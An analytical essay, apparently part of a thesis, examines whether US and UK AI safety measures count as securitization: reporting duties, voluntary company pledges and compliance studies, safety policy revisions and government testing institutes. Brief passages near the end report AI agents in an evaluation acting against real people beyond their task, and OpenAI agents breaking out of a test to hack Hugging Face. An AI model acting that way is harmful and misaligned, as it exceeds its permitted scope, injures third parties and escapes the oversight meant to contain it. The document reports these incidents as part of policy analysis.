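The bill that the House committee approved unanimously in April 2026 also counts against the idea that section 705 is an emergency power. It would limit priority contracts under Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, but would not place that condition on collecting information. It would forbid the president to use the collected information to obtain sensitive personal data, but would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. The committee evidently saw a difference between directing a company's production and asking it questions, and wanted the president to be able to ask at any time.

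### Or the sort of thing regulators always ask?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, use securitization theory to analyse the order. They collected 25 texts and statements on AI from American government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press, including Biden's order, the May 2023 extinction statement, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", taking the first codes from the theory and adding more after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

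The texts were coded to sort them into threat-based securitization, risk-based securitization (a category derived partly from Corry's idea of riskification) and ordinary politics. The order was mainly risk-based. "Risk" made up 42.24 per cent of its codings, "regulation" 20.32 per cent and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. The comparison text was the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. That report refers to China 696 times, and "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of its codings and "regulation" 3.34 per cent.

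Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude from this, and from the content of the duty, that many proposed AI policies do not need securitization. Requiring developers above some threshold to report on their training and test results can, they write, "easily fall within the bounds" of normal politics, and is standard practice in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They contrast this with having a government or an international agency register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability, which would probably have to wait until people accepted AI as a security threat.

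The figures are not enough to support the conclusion. They describe the language of the entire order, which runs to more than a hundred pages and also covers matters such as privacy. Section 4.2 takes up only a few of those pages, and its vocabulary is more military than that of most of the order. A document in which a president instructs civilian agencies will also mention regulation more often than a report by a national security commission, regardless of the views on AI behind either document. And word counts cannot show whether a measure stays within existing law. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves qualify the result, finding that the order presents its approach as exceptional in treating AI differently from other risks and in naming national security as the thing that needs protection.

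Their comparison with medicines and aircraft is more persuasive, because it concerns what companies had to do. Drug companies give regulators far more information than section 4.2 required from AI developers, and they need permission to sell their products, which AI developers did not. But the comparison fails on the legal basis. Congress passed the food and drug statute to regulate drugs, and gave an agency that task. Congress had not voted for a system of AI safety reports, so Biden used a law written for another purpose. Critics objected mainly to this use of the law, and the fact that the duty itself was ordinary does not answer their objection.

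### Applying the four tests

The rule-breaking test requires a rule that would otherwise have bound the government. The only serious candidate is the principle that an agency may regulate only where Congress has authorised it. If the Mercatus Center is right about the Act, Biden broke that rule, but it would still be odd to call the result an extraordinary measure in the theory's sense. Biden's officials never argued, as British ministers did in 2001, that the danger entitled them to set a rule aside. They argued that they were acting within the statute, and they opened their reporting rule to public comment. Presidents fairly often lose cases about the limits of statutes, and most of those cases have nothing to do with security.

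The acceptance test gives no clear sign of securitization either. AI companies accepted the duty, but for reasons that had little to do with extinction. The burden was small, and they were already sharing some of the same information. Congress did not vote on the duty, and the most vocal Republicans rejected it. The test is about whether an audience accepts a break with the rules, and the administration did not ask any of these audiences to approve one. Trump could then end the policy with a signature, as a new president can with any executive order.

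The reporting duty comes closest to being an extraordinary measure on the legal test. It involved no new law or new grant of emergency powers, so Floyd's first two categories do not apply. Her third covers a state that turns its existing security apparatus or emergency legislation on a new issue. The duty can reasonably be said to meet that wording, since it applied a Korean War statute to AI models, but the fit is imperfect. Congress has written into the Act that it concerns industrial capacity in peacetime as well as in emergencies and war, and has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, by the research service's count. The issue was not entirely new either, given the 1994 assessment, although the purpose was. The bureau had previously asked whether an industry could supply the armed forces, and now it also asked whether the industry's products were dangerous. Because the duty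 relies on about the mildest power in the Act, its match with Floyd's third category deserves little weight.

The cloud provision meets the legal test more clearly. A president can use the 1977 statute only while a declared emergency is in force, and nobody had used it before to monitor the training of AI models. But the emergency had been declared eight years earlier, in response to foreign hacking, and presidents had routinely renewed it. If Commerce had finished the rule, it would have rested on an exceptional legal power but worked in practice like the identity checks that banks carry out on their customers.

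The remaining test, action and justification, is whether somebody acted and gave the declared threat as the reason. The Commerce Department did act, by sending out the survey and drafting a rule. The reasons it gave in the Federal Register concern the defence industry. Its Bureau of Industry and Security argued that manufacturers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software would need advanced models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building them, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could sabotage or steal them. The bureau said the government also had to prepare for adversaries or terrorists who might use such models to develop weapons. Its announcement mentioned abuses that could undermine "global security and stability", which is as close as it came to citing a danger beyond the United States. The reports were also supposed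 to help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of more such models, the reverse of what the signatories of the March letter had wanted.

The duty comfortably passes this test if the threat is to national security, but there is little evidence that it passes if the threat is the one scientists and company heads described in 2023. That evidence consists mainly of the questions about self-replication and the mention of models that evade human control, which would not be expected in an ordinary industry survey, such as one of aluminium producers. Biden's advisers had probably listened to people who were worried about losing control of AI. But Baker had already discussed surveying AI companies under section 705 in 2021, and whatever its officials privately feared, the department had to justify the duty in terms of national defence because the Act allowed no other reason.

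## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their AI models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights and share information about risks. No statute required these promises. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

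Sixteen companies made more demanding promises on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists most of the leading American developers, along with Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four others (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) signed later, for a total of twenty.

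### What the companies promised

The eight pledges in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) range from fairly specific to very vague. Companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts red-team each major new model for bias and for the ability to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hack, control physical equipment and self-replicate. They would restrict unreleased model weights to employees who needed them for their jobs, and set up a programme to detect insider threats. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant release. Finally, they promised to study risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, though the last promise is so vague that it would be hard to break.

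Pledges about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, these pledges instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The White House justified the pledges by citing risks to American society, the economy and national security. It did not mention extinction, and self-replication is the only item on the list that clearly recalls that spring's warnings. It called the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations covering the same matters took effect. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, likewise called them a valuable first step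 that had to lead to binding rules.

The Seoul commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeated most of the White House list and added a procedure for severe risks. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company had chosen them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in its assessments.

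The promise to stop is the closest the companies collectively came to the pause demanded in the March 2023 letter. But each company would choose its own threshold and judge for itself whether a model had crossed it. The preamble also describes the eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise to stop, as the companies' "approaches", and allows these to evolve as long as a company publishes its reasons. Read literally, this wording would let a company withdraw the promise if it publicly explained why.

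Neither set of pledges included penalties or named an inspector. On the day of the White House announcement, Fortune (2023) pointed out that the companies had agreed to outside oversight, but nobody had said who would audit them or hold them accountable. The US Federal Trade Commission can in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, as it has done with privacy policies. It does not seem to have brought a case over these pledges, so in practice the risk for a company that broke one was bad publicity.

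### How many of the promises did they keep?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check of the 2023 pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two team members independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

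The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent, Google at 77 per cent and Microsoft at 73 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent.

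Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. Only the lower figure fits the rest of the data, because the commitment had three indicators and no company met all three. The five companies that scored above zero could therefore have earned at most ten of the 48 available points, or 21 per cent. Companies also did badly on sharing information with government, where only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information. All sixteen published what their models could do, but they would probably have done so without the pledge, to advertise their products.

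These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish the companies' practices. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Other scores are too generous. For example, companies that made no audio or image models received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent.

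The study also did not try to determine what companies would have done without the pledges. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may mean only that a company had promised to continue what it was doing, and the pledges would be a poor example of action prompted by a warning.

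The Seoul pledges are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory had to publish a document by a fixed date. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the documents ten months after the deadline. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies from twenty signatories. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running index of these documents, six companies had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had not kept the pledge, including all three Chinese companies that signed.

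Not every published policy fulfilled the pledge. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft appear on all three of METR's lists, so at the end of 2025 fewer than a third of the signatories had a policy with the main features they had agreed to in Seoul.

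METR compared companies' written commitments, which do not show whether the companies follow them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell, and proposes that companies hire independent reviewers to check. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to doing so.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and advertised that it beat rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it made the model available to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions according to TIME. It published nothing about safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the company had tested the model but would publish a model card, its usual safety document, only after the experimental phase.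 Six days later Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed Google had broken its promises to the White House and at the summit.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results. It had found that the model was significantly better in areas such as hacking, but not yet at a dangerous level. Google now mentioned outside testers but did not name them. It had earlier declined to tell Fortune whether they included Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

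On 29 August sixty British parliamentarians published an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. The letter was organised by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It then told TIME that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute, three named firms and others, but that the institute had received it only after the public release.

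PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the spirit of one paragraph of the Seoul commitments, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly violated another, on explaining the role of outsiders. The first charge is weak because Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the paragraph requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The second is stronger because Google avoided a direct question for months, but the paragraph sets no deadline and Google did eventually answer.

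The White House text seems to me a better basis for the complaint, because it requires a report on every significant public release of a model more powerful than the industry frontier. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model, and a release to hundreds of millions of people is public whatever the company calls it. Still, Google could reply that it published a report and had not been given a deadline.

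Google did not pay a fine or withdraw the model. Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports from the web, 22 days after release. It decided not to write one for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model. When the letter appeared, xAI had not published a safety report on Grok 4, which it had released in July.

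### Company policies since Seoul

Anthropic published the first company safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before either summit. If a model reached a given level of capability, such as the ability to help people with basic training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place before going further. In May 2025 the company applied the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had defined in detail, which included filters to block dangerous requests and answers. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary policy changed how a company treated its products.

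On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a much looser version. It had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new text drops this language. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. But it now only recommends some stronger measures for the industry as a whole, including protecting model weights from theft by foreign states.

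Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. Its tests could not clearly determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and a single company could not meet the highest security standards alone. It also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have been expensive.

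The old promise was also weaker than many people assumed. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that such a clause is useful because it makes a company's response to its rivals predictable, but that the response is to reduce protection.

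In place of the dropped promise, Anthropic agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. Outside experts will review the reports in certain circumstances. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not have kept. They still worry that other companies will drop similar promises without publishing similar reports. Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July. In November its chief executive, Amodei, still wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

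Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them while it is still in development. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks, and it had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company announced tighter security for its research environments and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing required, a considerable increase for a voluntary measure.

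On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, its first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for release instead of abandoning the model. The Seoul text permits this if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were, and by then it was rewriting the framework that defines the threshold.

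### Self-regulation, or a way around the legislature?

The simplest view of the voluntary commitments is that they were normal politics. Governments often ask an industry to regulate itself before they pass a law, including on matters that nobody considers a threat to survival. In 1998, for example, the European carmakers' trade association promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. The Commission had made clear that it would propose a law if they failed. By 2008 the average new car in the European Union still emitted about 154 grams, and in 2009 the Union adopted a binding limit with fines.

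The carmakers' emissions agreement was in some ways more serious than the AI companies' commitments. It set a single target that officials measured every year, so everyone could see that the industry had missed it. The AI companies chose their own thresholds, and outsiders usually had to rely on the companies' own accounts of the results. If the emissions agreement was ordinary politics, it is hard to see why a weaker agreement on AI should count as emergency action.

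A serious objection builds on Roe's argument that a government can act exceptionally by rushing a law through parliament. A voluntary agreement avoids parliament. Officials and company executives settle the terms among themselves, without hearings, amendments or votes, then publish the finished text. The companies may not feel entirely free to refuse, because the same government can investigate them, regulate them and buy their products. When it announced the 2023 pledges, the Biden administration said that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". On this view, the danger from AI gave the executive branch an excuse to make policy with a handful of firms and without elected legislators.

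I don't think the process makes the pledges extraordinary, though the objection describes it accurately. The pledges bound only the companies that signed them, and only loosely, unlike a law rushed through parliament, which binds people who had no proper chance to oppose it. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories missed the deadline without any apparent consequence, which probably would not have happened if the companies had felt coerced. The governments did not claim that the danger entitled them to bypass the legislature, and the White House promised to seek legislation. Bypassing a legislature is also not unique to security policy, since the European Commission had bargained with carmakers in much the same way.

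A more plausible worry is that voluntary pledges make it easier to delay legislation. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in May 2024 whether the pledges were enough, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Peter Kyle, who became the responsible minister after the election that July, had said during the campaign that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation because it wanted to align with the Trump administration, so the pledges were at most a convenient substitute. California, New York and the European Union have since made such safety policies compulsory for some developers, so the pledges helped prepare for legislation there.

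The pledges fail the rule-breaking test, because no government set aside a rule that bound it, and the legal test, because they involved no new law or emergency power. Some companies do meet the action-and-justification test, because they changed their conduct and cited severe or catastrophic risk as the reason, as Anthropic did with its filters and OpenAI with its monitoring. These companies could act on the threat themselves, so they also fit Floyd's definition of a securitizing actor better than most signatories of the 2023 letters.

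The threat the companies cited was usually narrower than the one in the extinction statement. According to METR's summary, eleven of the twelve published policies cover chemical or biological weapons, but only three, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, name misalignment or loss of control as a separate category. Several others cover related dangers, such as AI that automates AI research or copies itself. Anthropic's change of policy is further evidence against reading the pledges as emergency measures. Securitization theory predicts that a threat to survival will take priority over ordinary concerns such as market position, but Anthropic decided it could not keep its strictest promise unless its competitors made the same one.

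## Government AI safety institutes

In Seoul the companies agreed to consider outside evaluations of their models. At the start of 2023, no government had a team that could carry them out. Britain and the United States each built one that year, and both announced permanent institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. New bodies like these are useful evidence of whether governments took emergency measures, because a government in a hurry may exempt them from the hiring and spending rules that slow down other agencies.

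### From a taskforce to two institutes

Britain's AI safety institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers announced the taskforce in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, with £100 million in funding. Its main purpose was to help Britain build and adopt its own foundation models. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, as chair. According to the official notice, which FE News reprinted, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

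By September the body had a narrower purpose and a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Taskforce called itself a "start-up inside government" that would evaluate the most advanced models so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It gave cyberattacks and biological threats as examples of growing risk. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

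Kamala Harris announced the American institute while in London for the summit. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute outlasted Biden's executive order. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

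By November 2026, the US institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and President Trump had begun a campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI". In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter on the term during a nationwide halt to flights.

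Other governments set up similar bodies, and in 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members compare testing methods and tools, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document on good practice. The network advises on how to measure models and has no authority over the companies that make them.

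### Small budgets and no power to compel

Neither institute seems to have a statute of its own. British ministers created AISI by administrative decision, as they can create any unit within a department, and they fund it from the department's budget, which Parliament approves. The American centre relies on NIST's general authority to do research and develop standards. A British minister or the US commerce secretary can therefore rename, move or close their country's institute without a new law.

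Both institutes moved closer to the head of government in 2026. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced in July that responsibility for AISI would pass from the technology department to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which focuses mainly on growth and the use of AI in public services. The American change was informal. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI had recently been asked to report to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the agency's report as carried by ABC News, quotes critics who fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others hoped that the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money.

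The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the roughly $80 million budget of Britain's AISI. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, while the Associated Press calls the American centre tiny. The centre also lacks a permanent leader. In April 2026 it hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

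Neither AISI nor CAISSI can make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* likewise refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers, though the centre also has a part in the 2026 scheme for reviewing models before release.

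### How a model reaches the testers

The process starts with an agreement between the government and a company. AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under memoranda of understanding, which normally create no legal duties, and has a separate research partnership with Google DeepMind. The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed later, and that the centre renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives. The new agreements cover testing before release, assessment after release, and joint research.

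When a company has nearly finished a model, it gives the testers remote access, sometimes to a version with weaker safeguards, because refusals may prevent them from seeing what the model can do. The testers ask it specialist questions, set it hacking tasks in simulated networks and look for ways around its safeguards. They then report their results privately to the company so that it can fix the problems they found. AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

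A bad test result has no legal consequences. The company can delay the model, add safeguards or release it unchanged. An institute can publish its findings, but it needs the company's cooperation to test the next model, so it is probably reluctant to embarrass the company.

AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that other countries then became interested in working with AISI. The finding gave governments a reason to prepare but did not give AISI any say over who could use the model.

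An institute needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, but it usually gets the model only when everybody else does. AISI and CAISI jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and AISI reports that it was worse at hacking than the leading American models. AISI has also tried to measure this gap by finding which older closed models perform about as well as a new open one. It found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So if a test before release reveals a dangerous skill in a closed model, the company's safeguards may protect the public for about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar skill.

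Voluntary access can also fail. Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it publicly, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The request cut off AISI's main source of evidence, and Britain had no legal means of restoring it. The White House reversed its position after 17 days, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

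Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs its evaluations. AISI resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

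### Was the Taskforce exempt from ordinary rules?

If building these institutes broke any rules, they were probably rules on government hiring or spending. Of the two institutes, Britain's seems more likely to have broken such rules, because ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, a real emergency body. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* attributes the earlier body's success to sweeping powers, a ring-fenced budget, fast approval by ministers and a willingness to spend under uncertainty. In its notice of Hogarth's appointment, the government promised the AI version "the same agility and delegated authority".

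The Treasury gives every British department delegated authority to commit money up to a set limit without asking first, and even a generous limit is part of the ordinary system of control. There is no sign that the Taskforce could direct other departments or that anyone suspended the rules on public spending for it. Hogarth hinted at the opposite in a later progress report for AISI, where he mentioned the "difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without describing them.

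Ministers apparently chose Hogarth without an advertised competition, which is lawful and not unusual. When a member of Parliament asked about direct ministerial appointments in the technology department, Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, gave a list that included the prime minister's adviser Matt Clifford. The rules on conflicts of interest still applied. The UK government said that Hogarth had agreed to measures that included selling personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, told a House of Lords committee that the Taskforce followed the same procedures as the rest of the department. However, Munby (2023) refused to publish the signed agreement with Hogarth because it was commercially sensitive, so the committee could not check whether it was adequate.

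AISI did get an exception to a hiring rule. The law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the regulator in 2024. AISI wanted to hire people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The department argued that it had to set up the team quickly to meet "an urgent strategic goal", and that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

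The Commission responded by piloting what it calls class approvals, which let AISI hire a small number of people for defined types of job without an open competition. AISI had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and let the Commission monitor the results. The pilot went well, so the Commission raised the limit on hires and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

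AISI also has flexibility on pay and nationality. A 2026 advertisement for its Chief Research Officer offers £230,000 to £240,000, while AISI advertised the job of director, who runs the whole institute, at £100,000 to £162,500. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but applies the usual civil service restrictions to the rest. The government is probably using existing discretion here too, since Treasury ministers can approve unusually high salaries and a 1955 statute lets the government certify exceptions to the ban on employing most foreigners.

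On a literal reading, the hiring exemption might pass the rule-breaking test, since a rule that would otherwise have bound the department did not apply, partly because of urgency. But the department asked for permission, the regulator set conditions, and Parliament had written the exception into the same Act as the rule. Governments also use the exception for ordinary purposes. Owen's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* mentions the Covid-19 Test and Trace scheme but also the census, a routine exercise that needs many statisticians once every ten years.

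The exemption is a rare case in AI policy of an identifiable audience agreeing to relax a rule. The Commission was the "enabling audience" whose consent AISI needed, and it accepted a case based on scarce skills and a deadline. The Commission mentioned AISI's aim of protecting the public from the risks of frontier AI, but it did not have to believe that humanity was in danger. The exemption is therefore weak evidence of securitization under the acceptance test.

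The institutes mostly do not meet the legal test for extraordinary measures. No legislature passed a law that only a threat could have justified, and no executive received emergency powers. Floyd's third category, the use of existing security agencies to address a new issue, fits a little better. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that brings together the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to test AI models for national security risks. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. These agencies contribute expertise, but there is no indication that they have used surveillance or coercive powers against AI developers on the institutes' behalf.

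### Testers without a veto

Much of the institutes' work is that of a standards body such as NIST, which sets out how to measure something and leaves others to use the method. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. In November 2026 the American centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, which is normal procedure for a standards body and close to the opposite of emergency action.

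The institutes go further than most standards bodies when they test a named product before it goes on sale, but neither can block a release, order a recall or compel a company to hand over records. A drug regulator can refuse to license a medicine whose trials go badly, and an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. The Associated Press compares the American centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards, but that agency can also order a recall. Even bodies that only make recommendations can often demand evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena an airline's records after a crash.

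By this measure, governments gave the AI safety institutes less formal authority than they give the regulators that deal with faulty brakes. That would be easier to understand if the institutes were a temporary arrangement until legislatures passed stronger rules. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

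Keeping testers separate from regulators may have two advantages. Companies may share more with a body that cannot punish them, and scientists who might earn far more elsewhere may prefer research to enforcement. The White House's request in September weakens the first argument, because companies stopped giving AISI their models once a more powerful government objected, despite their goodwill towards the institute.

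### What the new names changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British renaming at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the renamed AISI would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and other security bodies, set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The research institute AI Now saw the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, and considered those uses a security risk in themselves.

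The British evidence suggests that danger to humanity remained a reason for the work even as the government emphasised national security. The Taskforce had already named cyberattacks and biological threats in 2023. At its launch, the Safety Institute promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. When the government renamed the institute, it dropped bias and misinformation but kept loss of control. Ten days after Munich, in a statement to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

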